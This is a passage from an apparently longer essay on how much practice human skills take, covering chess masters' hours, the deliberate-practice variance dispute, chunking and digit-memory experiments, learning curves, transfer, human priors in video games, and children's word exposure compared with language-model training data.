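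Keeping up a skill also takes time, which the sum of learning and execution leaves out. The older pianists matched the young ones if they kept practising for around 10 to 15 hours a week, or 520 to 780 hours a year. Someone with 1,000 hours a year to spare could therefore keep only one skill at that level, or perhaps two if the second took less upkeep. She might learn five skills to a high standard over her life, but she could not keep all five at that level at once.

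Ericsson cites 1981 work by John Hayes as evidence that composers also take about ten years of experience to achieve international success. This evidence comes from people who succeeded, so it may show how long they took, but it doesn't show how many others studied composition for ten years without writing anything that orchestras wanted to play.

### Scientists

A criterion level is harder to choose for science. A doctorate is one candidate, since examiners award it for original research, but its length depends on country and funding as well as on how hard the subject is to learn. Another is a scientist's first publication or best work. Ericsson cites a 1936 study by Evelyn Raskin, in which outstanding scientists and authors typically published their first work at about twenty-five and their best about ten years later.

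To convert these ages into rough hours of work, suppose that a student starts university at eighteen and spends 2,000 hours a year on her science. She would publish her first work after 14,000 hours and her best after 34,000. These totals would include much routine work, such as marking essays and repairing equipment, and would leave out everything she learned at school. They also come from the careers of outstanding people, so they are a poor guide to how many hours an ordinary researcher needs.

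Raskin's data on ages are now ninety years old, and the standard for mastery in science changes over time. A discovery has to be new, so a student must first learn enough of what others have found, and that amount grows with the field. Better teaching or narrower specialisation could keep the learning time down, but a student who specialises more narrowly learns a smaller skill. The standard in chess can also drift, because a rating depends on results against other players, but researchers can at least use the same numerical rating in every decade.

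### How far practice explains skill

Ericsson and his co-authors claimed in 1993 that differences in hours of practice might in principle account for most of the differences in skill, and that their theory did not need innate talent to explain why great performers are rare.

Macnamara et al. tested the claim by combining the results of 88 studies with a total of 11,135 participants. For each result, they took the correlation between accumulated practice and performance. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in people's performance a straight-line prediction from their hours of practice would account for. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, hours explain 25% of the variance.

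The published shares were low, and stayed low after Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018), in *Corrigendum*, corrected their analysis. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the corrected figures:

| Field | Share of variance, as first published | Share after correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
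| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

Practice explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. By their definition, a qualified teacher must design the practice for one student, who has a clear goal, gets immediate feedback and can try again. Macnamara et al. had counted any structured activity meant to improve performance as deliberate practice, including nursing students' hours in lectures.

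In one study of athletes, the combined total included hours spent watching the sport on television. State-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much as international athletes but had received one-eighth as much individual coaching. Adding these activities together can hide a strong effect of coaching, so the criticism is fair on this point.

Ericsson and Harwell kept only 14 of the 157 results, those in which people had practised alone or with individual supervision to improve a performance that researchers could measure reliably. The average correlation rose to 0.54, which means that practice explained 29% of the variance. They then corrected for measurement error, because errors in the recorded hours or in the performance scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction divides the share of variance by the reliability of each measure, where 1 would mean no random error.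 They assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

0.29 / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

So on their estimate practice explains 61% of the variance, more than four times the earlier figure for all fields.

Hambrick and colleagues answered that more than half of this figure depends on the correction. Ericsson himself had earlier put the reliability of people's practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the share falls to 46%, and at 0.9 it falls to 36%. Nobody knows the true reliabilities, so we can't tell from the data whether practice explains more than half of the variance.

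Hambrick and colleagues also objected that Ericsson kept changing the definition. In 2014 he rejected all but one of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had cited in support of his theory. Five years later, he and Harwell classified eight results as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected. If practice is so effective because of a teacher's guidance, the correlation should be clearly higher for practice with a teacher. But Ericsson and Harwell found correlations of 0.56 with a teacher and 0.51 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

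Ericsson and Harwell were right that some activities are much better practice than others, but their own results give little support for strictly requiring a teacher. Even by their estimate, hours of practice leave nearly 40% of the variance in performance unexplained.

### Explaining differences is not the same as stating a cost

A skill can take a lot of practice to learn even when practice explains little of the variance in performance. In the professions, practice explained about 1% of the variance, but surgeons still need training. If all surgeons train for a similar number of years, differences in training can't explain why some are better than others.

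Hambrick and colleagues distinguish one person's improvement over time from differences between people. In an early experiment by Ericsson and others, a college student practised memorising random digits for more than 200 hours and increased the number he could recall from 7 to 79. His result shows how much he improved with practice, but not whether people who practise more also tend to remember more digits.

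Suppose three chess players stop practising as soon as they reach a rating of 2200, one after 3,000 hours, one after 11,000 and one after 23,000. Their ratings are the same, so their hours explain none of the variance in skill, yet each player needed all of their own practice to become a master. To show how much practice the skill takes, a tester should report the three totals. A correlation between hours and rating cannot replace them, because it would be the same if every player had needed ten times as long.

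The share of variance is still useful because it shows how well hours alone predict a person's skill. Where they predict it poorly, as in chess, a single average will be badly wrong for many people.

### Inherited differences and twins

Talent is an obvious candidate to explain the variance in performance that hours of practice don't. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) mentions genes, starting age and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) as possible factors. Ericsson and Harwell object that variance left unexplained by practice is not evidence for talent. They say researchers have so far found only very small genetic effects on expert performance, except those that act through height and body size.

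Identical twins can help show whether practice improves skill or the two are linked for another reason. They have practically the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. If one twin has practised the piano for thousands of hours more than the other and plays much better, practice is a likely cause. If they play equally well despite that difference, the link between practice and skill in the wider population may come from something else, such as inherited traits that make people both musical and willing to practise.

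In that case, hours of practice would depend partly on talent. A child who learns tunes easily may enjoy the piano more, practise longer and get better teachers. Hambrick and Elliot Tucker-Drob reported evidence in 2014 for this kind of link between genes and environment in musical accomplishment. Such a link makes it harder to divide skill into a part due to practice and a part due to talent, because the same inherited trait could raise both the hours someone practises and what they gain from each hour.

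Whether the differences between people are genetic matters less when measuring how long each person takes to learn. A slow learner who needs 23,000 hours has to put them in whether the reason is her genes, her teachers or a late start. The cause matters when someone wants to shorten that time, or to predict it for a person who has not started yet.

### Errors in recalled hours

Few people can say accurately how many hours a week they practised when they were eleven. The violinists' estimates of their current practice correlated fairly well with their diaries for a week, at 0.74. For chess players the correlation was 0.60. But Ericsson and Harwell report that when athletes in one study gave their estimates twice, only those for the most recent five years were consistent, and estimates for a whole career depend heavily on the earlier years.

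Players' estimates of their practice hours could correlate highly with a diary and still give the wrong total. If every player remembered exactly twice as many hours as they had practised, the correlation would be perfect, but the average would be double the true figure. So reliability estimates, which are central to the dispute over variance, do not show whether 11,053 hours is too high or too low.

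Some errors probably inflate the figure. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied weekly hours by 52, which allows for no weeks off. If the players reported their hours for a normal week and took four weeks off each year, the mean would fall to about 10,200 hours. Players who stopped studying for a few years may also have overstated their hours for those years.

Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues suggest that people may also err by estimating their past practice from their present skill. A strong player might assume she must have worked very hard, and so remember more practice than a weak player with the same history. Practice would then seem to explain more of the difference in skill than it does.

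Macnamara et al.'s results for different recording methods are consistent with this. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies that used interviews, 12% in those that used questionnaires and only 5% in those where people or computers logged practice as it happened. The methods may also have been used for different kinds of skill, so the drop from 20% to 5% may not be due to bad memory alone.

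Ericsson and Harwell think that part of the wide range of practice hours in Gobet and Campitelli's survey reflects periods when players had stopped trying hard to improve and mostly played socially. This is plausible, but the range they cite for solitary practice, 1,612 to 14,196 hours, is actually the range for practice with others. The range for solitary practice was even wider, with the slowest player needing 22 times as many hours as the fastest.

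### People who stop and people who never get there

The average of 11,053 hours covers only players who became masters, so it leaves out anyone who kept playing but never reached a rating of 2200. People who gave up chess after a year were unlikely to be surveyed at all, because players filled in the questionnaire at a tournament in Buenos Aires. The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked in 1996 that people stop doing what they do badly. Long careers may therefore be partly a result of ability, as well as a cause of skill.

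The masters had practised with others for an average of 6,727 hours by the time they reached a rating of 2200. For a player with that much practice and a coach, Gobet and Campitelli's equation predicts a rating of about 2044, in the expert band. This suggests that a typical player with a master's hours does not have a master's rating, though the comparison is rough because the equation uses players' ratings and total practice at the time of the survey.

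Suppose ten people take up chess and four of them become masters, after 5,000, 8,000, 11,000 and 16,000 hours. Their average is 10,000 hours. If the other six give up after 5,000 hours each, the group has spent 70,000 hours, or 17,500 hours per master. The average of 10,000 hours shows how long successful players took, but a chess federation deciding how many juniors to train would need the higher figure. A beginner would also want to know that only four of the ten succeeded.

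In the real survey, some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters, longer than the slowest master had taken. A few may have become masters later, and Ericsson and Harwell would probably ask how much of that time was serious practice. But a player who has tried for that long has little reason to expect success soon. According to The Psychologist, Hambrick, Oswald and colleagues concluded that some people may never reach expert level in certain fields, however much they practise. This conclusion has to be tentative, because no survey can show what someone would have achieved with better teaching or another 10,000 hours.

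A tester who reports how long people take to become chess masters should therefore give the whole range, from about 3,000 hours to more than 23,000, and say that an unknown share of learners would never reach that level. A player still rated below 2200 after 25,000 hours may well have learned a language, a trade and how to bring up children, and nobody would cite her rating as evidence that she lacks general intelligence. General intelligence in people therefore cannot require that every person be able to master every skill.

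## Finding out what practice builds and whether it carries over to the next skill

The chess masters of Buenos Aires all practised for thousands of hours before they reached a rating of 2200. A master who then took up the violin would have an advantage over other beginners if those hours had improved her memory or her general ability to calculate, but not if they had given her only knowledge of chess. Psychologists have often studied this question by testing experts' memory, since recall of a chessboard or a string of digits is easy to score.

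### Recall of real and random chess positions

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players choose a move. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they spent their time on better moves. De Groot found a much clearer difference when he showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. His grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, and his weakest player barely 50%.

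In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a class A player and a beginner, who each saw a position for five seconds. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. Chase and Simon then put the pieces on random squares. All three players did worse on these boards than the beginner had on the real ones, and the master had no advantage.

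The master even had trouble with some of the real positions. He complained that they were taken from the middle of an exchange, so he couldn't get the sense of them. On nine calmer positions, his score rose from 62% to 81%, though the other two players improved by nearly as much.

Three players and a few random boards are a small basis for a claim about expertise, and the result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, tested 20 players and varied the viewing time from one second to sixty. The curves they fitted to the scores give these estimates for a one-second look:

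| Players | Pieces recalled, real positions | Pieces recalled, random positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masters | 71% | 19% |
| Experts | 34% | 15% |
| Class A | 25% | 9% |

Chess masters remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon think this is because familiar groups of two or three pieces sometimes turn up by chance, and masters know more of these groups. A generally better memory would also give masters an advantage on random boards, but it wouldn't explain why their advantage is so much larger on boards from real games.

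### Chunks and the moves they suggest

Chase and Simon explain the master's recall by chunking. A chunk is a group of pieces that a player has met so often that he can remember it as a single item. The process has three steps:

1. The player recognises a familiar group on the board, such as a castled king behind its pawns.
2. He keeps a label for the group in short-term memory, which can hold only a few items at once.
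3. When he rebuilds the position, the label leads him back to the full pattern in long-term memory, and he places its pieces in quick succession.

Five labels, each for a group of four or five pieces, are enough to remember 20 to 25 pieces. The beginner knows no such groups, so each piece takes up its own place in memory.

To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the pauses between pieces. They counted a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. Gobet and Simon report that pieces placed without such a pause between them were usually related in chess terms, for example because one defended the other, while pieces separated by a pause seldom were.

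A chunk can also suggest what to do. In the full theory, which Gobet (1998) describes in *Expert Memory*, each familiar pattern is the first half of a rule such as "when this pattern appears, consider that move." Chunks therefore work as heuristics. Suppose that a player's patterns reduce thirty legal moves to three worth considering. Looking ten moves ahead for both sides then gives 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would finish in under four seconds, but would need about eleven trillion years if it considered all thirty moves at each turn. The reduction helps only if the best move is among the three, so the player has to learn which move goes with each pattern as well as the pattern itself.

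### How many patterns a master stores

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin wrote a program that recognised stored patterns and used them to rebuild chess positions. It rebuilt more of the positions than class A players did, but less than masters did. They extrapolated from its results to estimate that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. Later writers often quote 50,000, roughly the number of words a competent English speaker knows.

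Gobet and Simon's later program, CHREST, needed 300,000 chunks to remember positions roughly as well as masters do, 10,000 to match experts and 500 to match class A players. They chose these sizes to match the players' scores, and the largest version still remembered slightly less than masters. They say they have no strong independent evidence of how many patterns a master stores. The estimates for masters are all large, but any exact figure depends on the program used to produce it.

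CHREST takes eight seconds to learn a new chunk, based on experiments in which people memorised verbal material. At that rate, storing 50,000 chunks would take 111 hours and storing 300,000 would take 667. The average master in Buenos Aires had practised for about 11,000 hours. If the eight-second figure is even roughly right, memorising patterns takes up only a small part of a master's practice. Much of the rest may be spent encountering the patterns, finding out which ones matter and linking them to good moves and plans. A collection of 50,000 diagrams would therefore not save a student most of the work.

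### How one student learned to remember 80 digits

Chunking theory held that a master stores a position as a few labels in short-term memory, so any task that fills short-term memory should erase them. A few years later, in 1976, Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them another task during the wait. Those players' scores fell by only 6 to 8%. Even looking for the best move in a different position had little effect.

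The college student who learned to recall 79 digits, called SF in *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980), gave psychologists a way to study where experts keep such information. Chase and Ericsson chose someone with an average memory and followed him from his first session, because nobody can tell how much of an established expert's ability was there at the start. SF came in for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for two years. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second. The next string was one digit longer if SF repeated them correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

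For four days SF repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped to more than ten digits. He was a keen long-distance runner, and he had begun to hear the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, which was close to the world record for the mile. Some groups cannot be times, so he later turned them into ages. For example, no time has 96 seconds, so he remembered 896 as a very old man of 89.6 years. After a hundred sessions he could code 95% of what he heard.

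Chase and Ericsson tested this account by changing the digits. His span fell by a fifth when they read out strings that he could not turn into running times, and rose by more than a quarter when every group could be a running time.

After three months of practice with digits, SF could still remember only about six consonants in a row, which is normal. So his short-term memory was the same size as before, and he had learned a way to put digits, and only digits, into long-term memory as fast as he heard them.

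Besides coding the digits, SF had to recall the groups in the right order. In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) call his solution a retrieval structure, a fixed set of places in long-term memory where he could put each group and find it again. Before each string, he decided how to divide it. He put three or four digits into a group, a few groups into a larger group, and later a few of those into a still larger one. After 264 sessions, his best result was 82 digits.

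Another volunteer coded digits as dates and times of day but never built a retrieval structure. She improved as fast as SF at first, then got stuck at about 18 digits and gave up after around a hundred hours. She gained much less from her practice than he did because she lacked half of the method. Chase and Ericsson also taught SF's system to a second runner, DD, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions. Being shown the method did not obviously save him any practice, though two runners are too few to be sure.

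SF's 250 hours of practice don't include the years of running that had taught him what a good mile time was. When Chase and Ericsson asked him to divide the whole range of running times into categories, he named 210. A student who had never followed athletics would have to learn those categories first or find a different code. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes a programme in which two people with average memories learned other codes, turning digits into historical dates or concrete nouns.

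### Long-term working memory and templates

Two theories extend the findings of the digit experiment to other kinds of expertise. In 1995 Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that practice gives experts retrieval structures for the material they work with, which let them use part of long-term memory as a workspace. They called this long-term working memory. In chess, the structure would be a mental board with 64 squares, where a strong player can place pieces as he sees them. A distracting task does little to disrupt his recall because the position is already in long-term memory.

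Gobet objects that this would have to happen implausibly fast. To store 32 pieces in five seconds, a player would need to attach one about every 0.16 seconds, whereas SF and similar experts took at least a second for each item. A player with such a board in his head should also remember random positions well, but masters don't. Gobet is not neutral, since he and Simon developed the rival theory. He concedes that the objection about speed fails if players store whole patterns instead of single pieces, but then pattern recognition provides most of the explanation, as in the original theory.

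In the template theory, chunks that a player meets very often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots for whatever varies. One template learned by the program CHREST has a core of 13 pieces from a common type of opening, and slots for details such as where the white king stands. Once the player recognises the core, he only has to fill in the slots. In the program, filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes eight seconds. When Gobet and Simon switched the slots off, the largest version's recall after ten seconds fell from 84% of the pieces to about 65%.

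Templates also explain how masters can remember four or five boards shown one after another, since one label per board may be enough. But a template for one opening won't help with a different opening, let alone with another skill such as playing the violin. In both theories, the structures that a chess master takes years to build contain only chess knowledge.

### Forecasting cost from a learning curve

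If a tester could predict the rest of a learner's progress from the first few weeks, measuring the cost of a skill would be much quicker. The usual formula for the purpose is the power law of practice:

T = *a* × N^(−*b*)

T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, *a* is the time on the first attempt, and *b* sets how quickly the learner improves. Suppose a beginner needs 60 seconds for her first chess puzzle of a certain type, and *b* is 0.3. She then needs about 30 seconds for the tenth puzzle, 15 for the hundredth and 7.5 for the thousandth. Each time she halves her time, the total number of puzzles she has done has grown about tenfold.

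Progress often follows a power law when researchers average many learners. But Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, analysed learners individually and found that an exponential curve usually fitted better. On an exponential curve, the distance to the learner's final level shrinks by the same percentage with every attempt.

Averaging exponential learning curves can produce something like a power law. Two learners might both start at 100 seconds, with one halving her time every ten attempts and the other halving his every hundred. Each learner's time falls by a constant percentage per attempt, but their average falls by 28% over the first ten attempts and by only 7% over the ten attempts after the hundredth, because by then the fast learner has almost no time left to save.

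The choice of curve makes an enormous difference to a forecast. If a tester knows only that the beginner took 30 seconds for the tenth puzzle and 15 for the hundredth, both curves fit perfectly:

| Time per puzzle | Puzzles needed, power law | Puzzles needed, exponential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| 7.5 seconds | 1,000 | 190 |
| 3.75 seconds | 10,000 | 280 |

The exponential in the table falls towards zero. Another exponential passes through the same two results but levels off at 10 seconds, so a learner on that curve would never reach 7.5. A learner whose times follow a power law would therefore reach 7.5 seconds after a great deal of practice, while one whose times follow an exponential would reach it soon or never.

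Real data often fail to distinguish a power law from an exponential. *In search of templates* followed two people who knew almost nothing about chess through fifteen sessions of memorising positions, and power functions described their progress. Gobet and Simon fitted curves to how much players remembered after different viewing times. For experts and class A players, an exponential explained 69% of the variance and a power law explained 67%. Those curves describe seconds of looking, not years of practice, but they show how small the difference in fit can be.

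A learning curve also can't predict when a learner will find a better method. A tester who fitted any smooth curve to SF's first four days would have predicted a final span of about nine digits. SF then thought of using running times, and about a month later he began to combine his groups into larger ones. Ericsson argues that people stop improving at everyday skills largely because these become automatic, and that experts avoid this by seeking out tasks they can't yet do. If so, a flat curve may show only that the learner has stopped looking for a better method.

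### Students who learn at similar rates from different starting points

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, had far more data than any of the memory experiments. They analysed 1.3 million observations in 27 datasets from online practice systems for mathematics, science and language courses, from elementary school to college. They divided each course into small skills, such as finding the area of a circle, and estimated how often each student was right before any practice and how much each practice opportunity helped that student. An opportunity was one attempt at a step that needed the skill, with feedback or a hint if the student got it wrong.

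Students started at about 65% correct on average, after any earlier lectures and reading. The lower half started at about 55% and the upper half at about 75%, but students improved at very similar rates, by about 0.1 in log odds per practice opportunity. This means the odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, grew by about a tenth each time. Near the average starting point, that adds roughly 2.5 percentage points per opportunity.

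Suppose mastery means being right 80% of the time and students learn at the same rate. A student who starts at 55% needs about twelve opportunities to practice, one who starts at 65% needs seven or eight, and one who starts at 75% needs about three. A teacher who counted only opportunities would wrongly conclude that the student who started at 75% learns four times as fast as the one who started at 55%. A student who learned twice as fast but started at 55% would need six opportunities, twice as many as an ordinary learner who started at 75%. A tester who compares a person with an AI system could make the same mistake, as in the example of the card player that started with much of the game built in.

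People may not learn harder skills at such similar rates. These students were learning small parts of a course that a school had judged suitable for them, and they got immediate feedback. The standard of 80% correct is also modest. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which can make students look more alike than they are. Some chess masters practised nearly eight times as long as others, and nobody has shown that different starting points account for all of that difference.

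### Near and far transfer

Transfer is the effect of learning one skill on learning another. Transfer to a similar skill, such as from the violin to the viola, is called near transfer, and transfer to a dissimilar one, such as from chess to mathematics, is called far transfer. Even near transfer failed when SF went from digits to consonants, because none of his codes fitted letters, although the task was otherwise exactly the same.

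Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported similar results in 1901. They had people practise judging the areas of paper rectangles until they became much more accurate, and then tested them on other sizes and shapes. Only part of the improvement carried over, and the amount varied a good deal from one test to another. Thorndike came to believe that practice helps with a second task only to the extent that the two tasks share elements. This view fits the chess and digit experiments, though it is hard to test without an independent way of identifying the elements.

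Changing the goal can change what people notice. Chase and Ericsson describe an experiment with go and gomoku, two games that use the same stones on the same board. In go, players try to surround the opponent's stones, while in gomoku they try to get five in a row. Researchers taught people both games and later showed them the same arrangement of stones twice, the second time rotated and with the colours swapped so that nobody would recognise it. When people thought the game was go, they remembered the stones that mattered in go nearly twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. When they thought it was gomoku, the result was the other way round. The chess program that had to visit all four corners needed new heuristics for a similar reason.

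Many schools teach chess or music in the hope of far transfer. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies of children given such lessons. In their 2016 analysis, chess instruction raised scores in mathematics, reading and general thinking skills by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil ahead of 63% of the comparison group. The effect of music training in their 2017 analysis was about half as large. But any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher may raise scores for a while. When the comparison group also started a new activity, the effect of music was close to zero. Few of the chess studies had such a comparison group, so chess itself may explain little of the larger average effect.

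These studies test whether children who have learned chess are better at mathematics afterwards, but not whether they would need fewer lessons to learn the next topic. Someone might start the violin no better than any other beginner and still learn it faster because she knows how to practise. To find out, researchers would have to follow people as they learned a second skill from start to finish, and compare their hours with those of people learning it as their first. For skills that take thousands of hours, such a study would last for years.

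### Learning how to learn

Harry Harlow ran this kind of study on small problems, with monkeys, and published it in 1949. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects, and food was always under the same one. The monkey had several tries, and then Harlow replaced both objects with new ones. On the first few problems, the monkeys improved slowly by trial and error. After about 300 problems, they had formed what Harlow called a learning set and needed only one try. They stayed with the first object they picked if it had food under it and switched if it didn't.

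So the monkeys had gone from needing many tries to learn a new problem to needing one. They carried over a method, since nothing about the old objects helped with the new ones. But the method worked because every problem had the same form, and it would not have helped them in a maze.

Schooling has a broader effect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people. Many of these studies relied on events outside the pupils' control, such as a law that raised the school leaving age, so brighter children staying in school longer could not explain the whole result. Each extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by one to five points, which is evidence that not all learning is narrow. But a school year takes perhaps a thousand hours and covers many subjects, and the tests include tasks that resemble schoolwork,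 so the higher scores may reflect many separate skills instead of one improved general ability.

School also teaches people to read, to follow an explanation and to keep working at something they find difficult. These skills make violin lessons possible, though they don't teach anyone to play. The knowledge a society has collected helps learners in the same way. Ericsson mentions that Roger Bacon, in the thirteenth century, thought mastering mathematics by studying alone took at least 30 to 40 years. Schools now teach roughly equivalent material to teenagers, who have better teachers and textbooks than Bacon had but presumably no better brains.

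Memory techniques combine a general method with knowledge of a particular subject. In another study by Gobet and Simon, a chess master learned to link each position to the name of a famous player. He could then remember up to nine boards and place as many as 160 pieces correctly. Linking new items to a familiar list is an ancient technique that also works for speeches and shopping lists. But someone who knew the technique and no chess would have had only single pieces to link to the names, instead of whole positions.

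Human experts therefore seem to have to learn each distant skill largely anew, as they would if most of what they learn consists of heuristics for one domain. They save some practice by reusing the means of learning, but nobody knows how much. If the chess player needed 5,000 hours for her first skill and 4,500 for each later one, her 60,000 hours would be enough for thirteen skills instead of twelve. To master twenty-four, she would have to save more than half of the practice on every skill after the first, and the evidence on distant skills gives no reason to expect that much.

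## Counting what a learner brings before practice starts

The chess player already had an evolved brain, a childhood and years of school when she took her first violin lesson at twenty. A tester who measures her learning only from that lesson doesn't count any of them. The same tester might also leave out an AI model's pretraining, the first, general stage of training on a very large body of data. Nobody can list everything that a person or a model starts with, but researchers can keep the learner from using some of it, or estimate what went into it.

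### A video game without familiar cues

People can often finish a simple video game within minutes, while programs that learn by reward may need millions of key presses. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this difference depends on what people already know. They began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people who had no instructions finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and needed two minutes and about 6,500 presses. A reinforcement-learning program needed about four million presses for either version, roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed with the pictures and 600 times as many as they needed without them.

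The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door without touching spikes or an enemy. Each version had 120 new players. The layout, reward and shortest route were the same in every version.

| What Dubey and colleagues changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
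| Plain coloured blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangerous objects looked pleasant, and useful ones dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hid which blocks were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues disappeared together | 20 | 40 |

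In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But players could still see that a block stood out from its background and was worth a visit. When decoys removed that clue too, players took almost twice as long as they had with plain blocks. Very general assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike, saved more time than knowing what a key is for. Babies seem to acquire the general assumptions first. They have a basic notion of objects by two months, but don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until about eighteen months.

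The 20-minute figure is probably too low for a typical player. Many people gave up on that version, even after Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and those who quit were presumably not the fastest. The players who kept going still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Reversing either of these in the ordinary game raised the average time to about three minutes.

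The altered games might simply have been harder to process visually. Dubey and colleagues tested this by giving a reinforcement-learning program similar versions of the small game. Hiding the objects or their meaning made no significant difference to the program's performance, but it needed nearly twice as many key presses when similar things no longer looked alike. They attributed the slowdown to the program's convolutional network, which treats a visual pattern the same wherever it appears on the screen. So even a program that supposedly started from nothing had a useful assumption built in.

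Hiding all the visual cues made people about eleven times slower in the large game. If it slowed them by the same factor in the small one, they would need about 33,000 key presses, still less than one percent of the program's four million. This is a rough calculation across two different games, and it can't show whether the remaining gap came from better learning or from knowledge the players kept. It does show how much removing some of the priors can change the result of a comparison.

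Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in what looked like empty space. Thirty people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Rats that learn about taste but not about light

Some priors affect only particular things an animal might learn. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweet water from a tube that set off a light and a noise when they drank. Some rats were later made ill by X-rays, and others got an electric shock. The ill rats then avoided sweet water but not water that came with the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

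Rats learned to avoid each cue when it was paired with one punishment but not the other. The shocked rats learned to avoid lights and noises, so the ill rats' failure to do so can't be explained by rats hardly noticing them.

Garcia (1981) reports that several journals rejected the paper. Garcia then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and the rats linked shock with size and illness with taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* acknowledges that the original study lacked important controls, and its author's laboratory did much of the later work to address these gaps.

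Rats can learn to avoid a taste after a single illness, even one that comes hours later. Florida State University's *Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a set of lecture slides, calls this preparedness, meaning that evolutionary history has made some associations easier to learn than others. In the wild, food that makes a rat ill usually has a taste, but a rat can't judge whether food is safe from a flash of light.

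How much practice a rat needs may depend on which two things it has to associate. A tester who studied only taste and illness would conclude that rats learn extremely fast, while one who studied only taste and shock might conclude that they hardly learn at all. If people are prepared in a similar way, a test made up of tasks that suited their ancestors would overstate their general intelligence, and a test made up of written tasks might overstate a language model's.

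### The words a child hears

The best-known difference in experience between people and AI models is the amount of language they learn from. A typical working-class American child hears about 6.5 million words a year, according to *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, though children differ widely. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* treats about 5 million words as up to a year of input. At 6.5 million a year, the chess player had heard 130 million words by the age of twenty, not counting what she had read. Developers typically train current language models on trillions of words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes. One trillion words is nearly 7,700 times as many as she had heard.

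The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a limited number of words. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. A person who hears 6.5 million words a year would take about fifteen years to hear 100 million and about a year and a half to hear 10 million. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) call 100 million words a human-sized amount in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

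Some models that stayed within this limit learned grammar well. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports that a few models in the 2025 competition distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. All of them did worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Wilcox et al. (2025) had similarly concluded from the first competition that human-scale data can teach a model robust generalisations about language, but that researchers had not yet achieved this with mechanisms that resemble a child's.

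Large language models can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability did not develop robustly in small models at the BabyLM scale. They cite earlier evidence that part of the mechanism behind it appears only after a model has read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. That evidence suggests that long pretraining gives a model facts and also makes later tasks easier to learn.

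*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten entries from the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words, as it stood on 8 September 2026. The top two are the team's own. The ten models chose the grammatical sentence 67 to 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On questions about everyday physical actions they scored 36 to 41, when guessing would give 37.5. A toddler who had heard 10 million words couldn't take this test, but would have learned about physical actions by handling objects.

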